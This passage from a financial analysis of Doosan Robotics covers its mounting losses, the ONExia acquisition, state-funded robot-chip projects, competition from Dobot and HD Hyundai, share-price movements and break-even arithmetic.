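The annual figures come from filings reported by Asia Today. Figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Doosan Robotics' own presentation, *2026년 2분기 경영실적* (2026). Those for the third quarter come from Quartr's *Doosan Robotics (454910) investor relations material* (2026), a machine-written summary for investors.

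The company gave different reasons for its losses each year. In November 2023 it blamed marketing abroad and a larger staff, according to 한's *두산로보틱스, 상장 후 첫 실적 발표…3분기 매출 전년比 56%↑*. A year later it cited high interest rates, the cost of new products and a new European branch, according to ZDNet Korea's *두산로보틱스, 3분기 적자폭 확대…영업손실 96억원*. For 2025 it attributed lower sales to US tariffs, and the larger loss to its research centre, new researchers and one-off costs of buying the American company ONExia, ZDNet Korea reported.

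Doosan Robotics' audited accounts for 2025 support only part of the last explanation. The direct costs of the purchase were 1.5 billion won, while the operating loss grew by 18.3 billion. Administrative and sales salaries rose by 4.6 billion, which is consistent with new hiring. But gross profit (sales minus the cost of making the products) also fell by 5.1 billion, and the company set aside 5.3 billion for customers who might not pay, more than twice as much as in 2024. Almost a third of the money customers owed at the end of 2025 was over a year late. Tariffs do not explain those old debts or the fall in sales in 2024.

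### Growth from ONExia and growth in robot sales

ONExia builds automated systems for the end of a production line, where goods go into boxes and onto pallets. Doosan Robotics bought 88% of the company in September 2025 for 32.3 billion won. ONExia had 25 years of project data, and its sales had grown by an average of about 30% a year, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Doosan Robotics Accelerates Push to Become an AI Robot Solutions Leader* (2025).

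Doosan Robotics' cobot revenue fell 42% in 2025, to 27.0 billion won. Total revenue fell only 30% because it included 6.0 billion won that ONExia contributed in four months.

김 (2026), an analyst at the broker DS Investment & Securities, puts automation systems at 38% of sales in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5.8 billion won. That leaves 9.5 billion won for robots, 80% more than the company's entire sales a year earlier. Quartr's *Doosan Robotics (454910) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also reports 80% growth for the parent company alone, and lists domestic government projects as one cause of the quarter's growth. Robot sales recovered, but from a very low base and probably with some help from public customers.

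Robot sales growth in the third quarter is less clear. Total revenue rose 59% to 16.2 billion won, but the 2025 quarter included only one month of ONExia's sales, about 1.5 billion won. Robot sales made up the remaining 8.7 billion or so. If automation systems again made up 38% of sales in the 2026 quarter, robot sales rose 16% to 10.0 billion won. If the share reached 46%, the company's target for the year, robot sales barely grew.

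Including ONExia in both years gives a better picture of the whole company. According to the accounts, Doosan's 2025 revenue would have been 46.0 billion won if it had owned ONExia from January of that year. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 65.5 billion won at an annual rate, which is 42% higher, so the purchase alone does not explain the increase.

The growth has barely reduced the losses:

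| Quarter | Revenue, 2025 → 2026 (billion won) | Operating loss, 2025 → 2026 (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.3 → 15.3 | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Second | 4.5 → 17.7 | 15.7 → 14.4 |
| Third | 10.2 → 16.2 | 15.3 → 13.4 |

Over the nine months, sales rose by 29.2 billion won, but the operating loss shrank by only 3.1 billion won. In its second-quarter presentation, Doosan attributes higher overheads to the research centre, larger premises in North America and pay for new AI researchers. The American subsidiary, which now includes ONExia, made a net loss of 10.7 billion won in 2025. Asia Today reports that the parent company has since given it about 23.9 billion won in new capital.

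Doosan wants ONExia's sales to reach 84.2 million dollars by 2030, according to Quartr's *Doosan Robotics (454910) Q2 2025 earnings summary*. Its sales in 2025 were about 19 billion won, or roughly 14 million dollars, including the months before the purchase. To reach the target, ONExia would have to grow by about 43% a year for five years, considerably faster than its past average.

### State support compared with research spending

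Government funding for the two projects averages 15 to 18 billion won a year while both are running. That is about half of Doosan Robotics' 2025 revenue and more than the company spent on research.

Asia Today reports that Doosan Robotics spent about 26% of its 2025 revenue on research, which matches the 8.5 billion won of development costs the company charged against that year's profit. The company also recorded 3.3 billion won of development spending as an asset, to charge over later years, which brings the total to 11.8 billion won, or 36% of revenue. It spent 6.0 billion won on research in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *Doosan Robotics (454910) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

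If Doosan Robotics received a third of the state money and its partners received the rest, the company would get 5 to 6 billion won a year, almost half of what it spent on research in 2025.

The awards also require a private contribution of 30.8 billion won, or 7 to 8 billion a year. If Doosan Robotics paid all of it, as the Korea Herald reported, the two projects would take up well over half of a research budget the size of its 2025 one. Companies can usually provide some of their contribution as staff time and equipment, so the cash cost would be lower. But engineers working on the Korean chip would have less time to work on products for 2027.

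By the end of 2025, Doosan Robotics had written off 14.0 billion won, more than half of the 26.7 billion won of development spending it had recorded as assets. The largest write-off was 6.3 billion won for software in 2024. The reasons listed in the accounts are cancelled development and changes in the business. The company has therefore paid for a good deal of technology that it did not turn into products, although write-offs are normal in research and early cancellation can save money.

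### Three launches in five years

| Planned year | Product | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI-based robot solutions using Agentic Robot OS | Probably NVIDIA |
| 2028 | Industrial humanoid | Probably NVIDIA |
| From 2031 | Cobots and industrial humanoid from the robot-chip project | Korean chip |

In March 2026, Doosan Robotics still had no public date for selling a humanoid, while Hyundai Motor and Rainbow Robotics were both aiming for 2028. By April, when The Korea Herald covered an NVIDIA executive's visit, Doosan was also aiming for 2028. In May, 김 wrote that the company had no clear results from its humanoid work yet.

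Doosan has not explained how the 2028 humanoid relates to the one the state is helping to fund. Two separate designs would be expensive for a company with a research budget of about 12 billion won. More likely, the later robot will be a new version of the earlier one, with similar arms and hands but a different computer. Doosan would then have customers and several years of operating data before the Korean chip arrived, which would make the 2031 launch much less risky.

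It would also mean that the state was paying partly to improve a robot that Doosan intended to build anyway. If the 2028 launch were delayed by two years, the two versions would compete for the same engineers, and Doosan would have little reason to sell both.

The company has missed earlier commercial goals. In 2023 it planned to expand from about 100 sales channels to more than 200 by 2026, but it had just over 100 dealers at the end of 2025. In 2024 it expected cooperation with its sister company Doosan Bobcat, a construction machinery maker, to add 100 billion won to sales in 2026, according to Quartr's *Doosan Robotics (454910) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2026). Total sales for the first nine months of 2026 were half that amount. By then the group had abandoned a restructuring that would have put Bobcat under Doosan Robotics, which removed much of the basis for the forecast.

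Doosan's sales volume will also make it hard to recover the cost of a chip. At an assumed average price of 25 million won per cobot, the 2025 sales of 27.0 billion won would correspond to about 1,080 robots. At that rate, Doosan would need more than nine years to sell 10,000 robots with the new chip.

### Competitors

Kim writes in the Korea Financial Times that Doosan Robotics is the largest cobot maker in Korea and the third largest in the world, but he gives no market share and does not say whether the ranking is based on the number of robots or on revenue.

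Universal Robots, the Danish company that established the cobot market and now belongs to the American firm Teradyne, had sales of about 300 million dollars in 2024, more than eight times Doosan's revenue. *Robotics Industry Q2 Revenue ‘Soars’… Rainbow, ROBOTIS, and DOOSAN See Rapid Growth* (Shin, 2026) reports that Korea's Samsung-backed Rainbow Robotics had revenue of 12.3 billion won in the second quarter of 2026. Doosan's revenue was higher, at 17.7 billion won, but included ONExia's.

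The Chinese cobot maker Dobot is a more worrying comparison. Its revenue more than doubled to 316.3 million yuan (about 60 billion won) in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). That is nearly twice Doosan's revenue for the same period. Dobot's gross margin is also higher, at 47.4%, compared with 13.4% for Doosan in 2025.

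This difference matters in a price war. If Dobot cut all its prices by a fifth and sold the same number of robots, its gross margin would still be 34%. With the same cut, Doosan would be selling below cost. The comparison is a little harsh on Doosan, because a 3.4 billion won write-down of unsold stock lowered its 2025 margin. Without the write-down, its margin would have been about 24%, and its prices after the cut would have been slightly above cost.

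Chinese companies also have official encouragement to enter Korea. The Shanghai Library's *韩国机器人产业机遇与中国企业出海报告* (2026), a report for companies expanding abroad, recommends industrial niches and key components as the most practical in the short term. It warns of strong local brands, demanding rules on data and AI, and customers who insist on local maintenance. Doosan has an advantage on all three. A Korean chip could strengthen that advantage with defence or nuclear customers that avoid Chinese computers, but a factory that only needs a robot to stack boxes on pallets will probably care more about price.

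HD Hyundai Robotics is competing more directly for the work that Doosan wants its humanoid to do. Its two-armed robot has five-fingered hands and runs an AI model that the company is developing itself. Kim (2026) reports in Sports Chosun that the robot will start with assembly and kitting (collecting the parts for each job) and may later move on to welding and painting. The company also wants to use the AI in its existing industrial robots and cobots. The robot was still under development in October, when *HD Hyundai Robotics unveils dual-arm robot as FIX 2026 opens* (Wang, 2026) covered its first public showing. Neither reporter gives a price or a sales date.

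### The stake in Aidin Robotics

The Sports Chosun article of October 2026 dates HD Hyundai's purchase of a stake in Aidin, Doosan's partner in the robot-chip project, to "last September". The article is translated from Korean, in which the usual phrase means the most recent September, so the purchase was most likely in 2026. The project's partners were settled at the end of August 2026, so HD Hyundai probably bought its stake just after Aidin committed to Doosan. If HD Hyundai instead bought the stake in September 2025, it did so two months before Doosan signed its own agreement with Aidin, and Doosan presumably accepted Aidin's connection to HD Hyundai.

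The article does not give the size of HD Hyundai's stake in Aidin, so it could be anything from a small financial investment to one with real influence. Even a small investment can come with access to management. Doosan Robotics has invested only 2.4 billion won in another robotics company, Pleto Robotics, but can take part in Pleto's board, according to Doosan's accounts. If HD Hyundai has similar rights at Aidin, Doosan will need strict rules on who may see the specifications of its sensors and hands.

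### The share price

| Date | Price (won) |
|---|---|
| Initial offer, October 2023 | 26,000 |
| High on 30 January 2026 | 130,600 |
| 18 May 2026 | 117,900 |
| 26 November 2026 | 51,700 |

The shares rose 3.19% on 26 November, seven weeks after the news of the awards. The investor page *Doosan Robotics Aktie* attributes the rise mainly to the two research projects and to renewed interest in robotics. It gives no price for 6 October, when a reaction to the awards would have been easiest to recognise.

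The same page gives other explanations. Investors were looking forward to the CES technology fair in January, and Samsung had promoted developers of humanoid robots. Shares in six of the eight Doosan companies also rose that day. Rainbow gained only 0.76% and Robotis fell 2.77%, which is evidence against a general enthusiasm for robots.

The rise was also ordinary for this share. V-Lab's *Doosan Robotics Inc GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026) forecast a volatility of 52% in February. If this figure is annualized, as is usual, a typical daily move is 52% ÷ √252 ≈ 3.3%, with 252 trading days in a year. If daily moves are normally distributed, the price would move by at least 3.19% on about one day in three.

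The day's rise added about 104 billion won to the total value of the company's 64.8 million shares, more than the entire budget of the two projects, including the money for the other partners. Investors may believe the research will lead to much larger sales, but they have no measurements of the chip or test welds to base this on. They had also known since August that the company expected results from government robot programmes, so the share price may have reflected some of the news before the announcement.

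### The investment case and the doubts

The best argument for the company is that it has enough money to wait. At the end of 2025 it had no bank loans and held 197 billion won in cash and short-term deposits, enough to cover more than three years of operating losses at the 2025 level. Its parent, Doosan Corporation, made an operating profit of 459.4 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to 김 in *두산, AI 열풍에 영업익 두 배 '껑충'…전자BG 역대 최대 매출*. The DS analyst thinks the company's main strengths are the group's ability to pay for development and to use the robots in its own businesses. ONExia also had a 13.5 million dollar order backlog in the Americas in early 2026.

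Doosan Robotics' listed sales to other Doosan companies in 2025 were only about 67 million won, or 0.2% of its revenue, and none were to Doosan Enerbility. This figure would not include purchases through outside dealers. Sales to the group could rise if Enerbility orders robots after the welding project's trial.

Brokers' forecasts for 2026 were much too optimistic about profit. In May, *Robotic Warfare 2* (2026) recommended the shares with a target of 145,000 won and forecast an operating profit of 13 billion won for the year. After nine months of losses, Doosan would need an operating profit of 53 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that. The DS analyst predicted a loss of 27 billion, which the company had nearly reached by the end of June. He also forecast sales of 90 billion, which would require fourth-quarter sales of 41 billion, more than in all of 2025.

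At 51,700 won a share, the company is worth about 3.4 trillion won, or 51 times its annual sales at the 2026 rate. Buyers at that price are paying almost entirely for future products. A simple calculation shows how much has to change before those products make money:

break-even sales = overheads ÷ gross margin

Doosan's overheads were 63.9 billion won in 2025. At that year's gross margin of 13.4%, it would need sales of about 477 billion won to break even. At Dobot's margin of 47.4%, it would need about 135 billion, twice its present rate. The DS analyst expects a small profit in 2027 on sales of 121 billion, which would require a higher margin than Dobot's unless Doosan cut its overheads. A cheaper chip could raise the margin, but it will arrive at least four years after that forecast.
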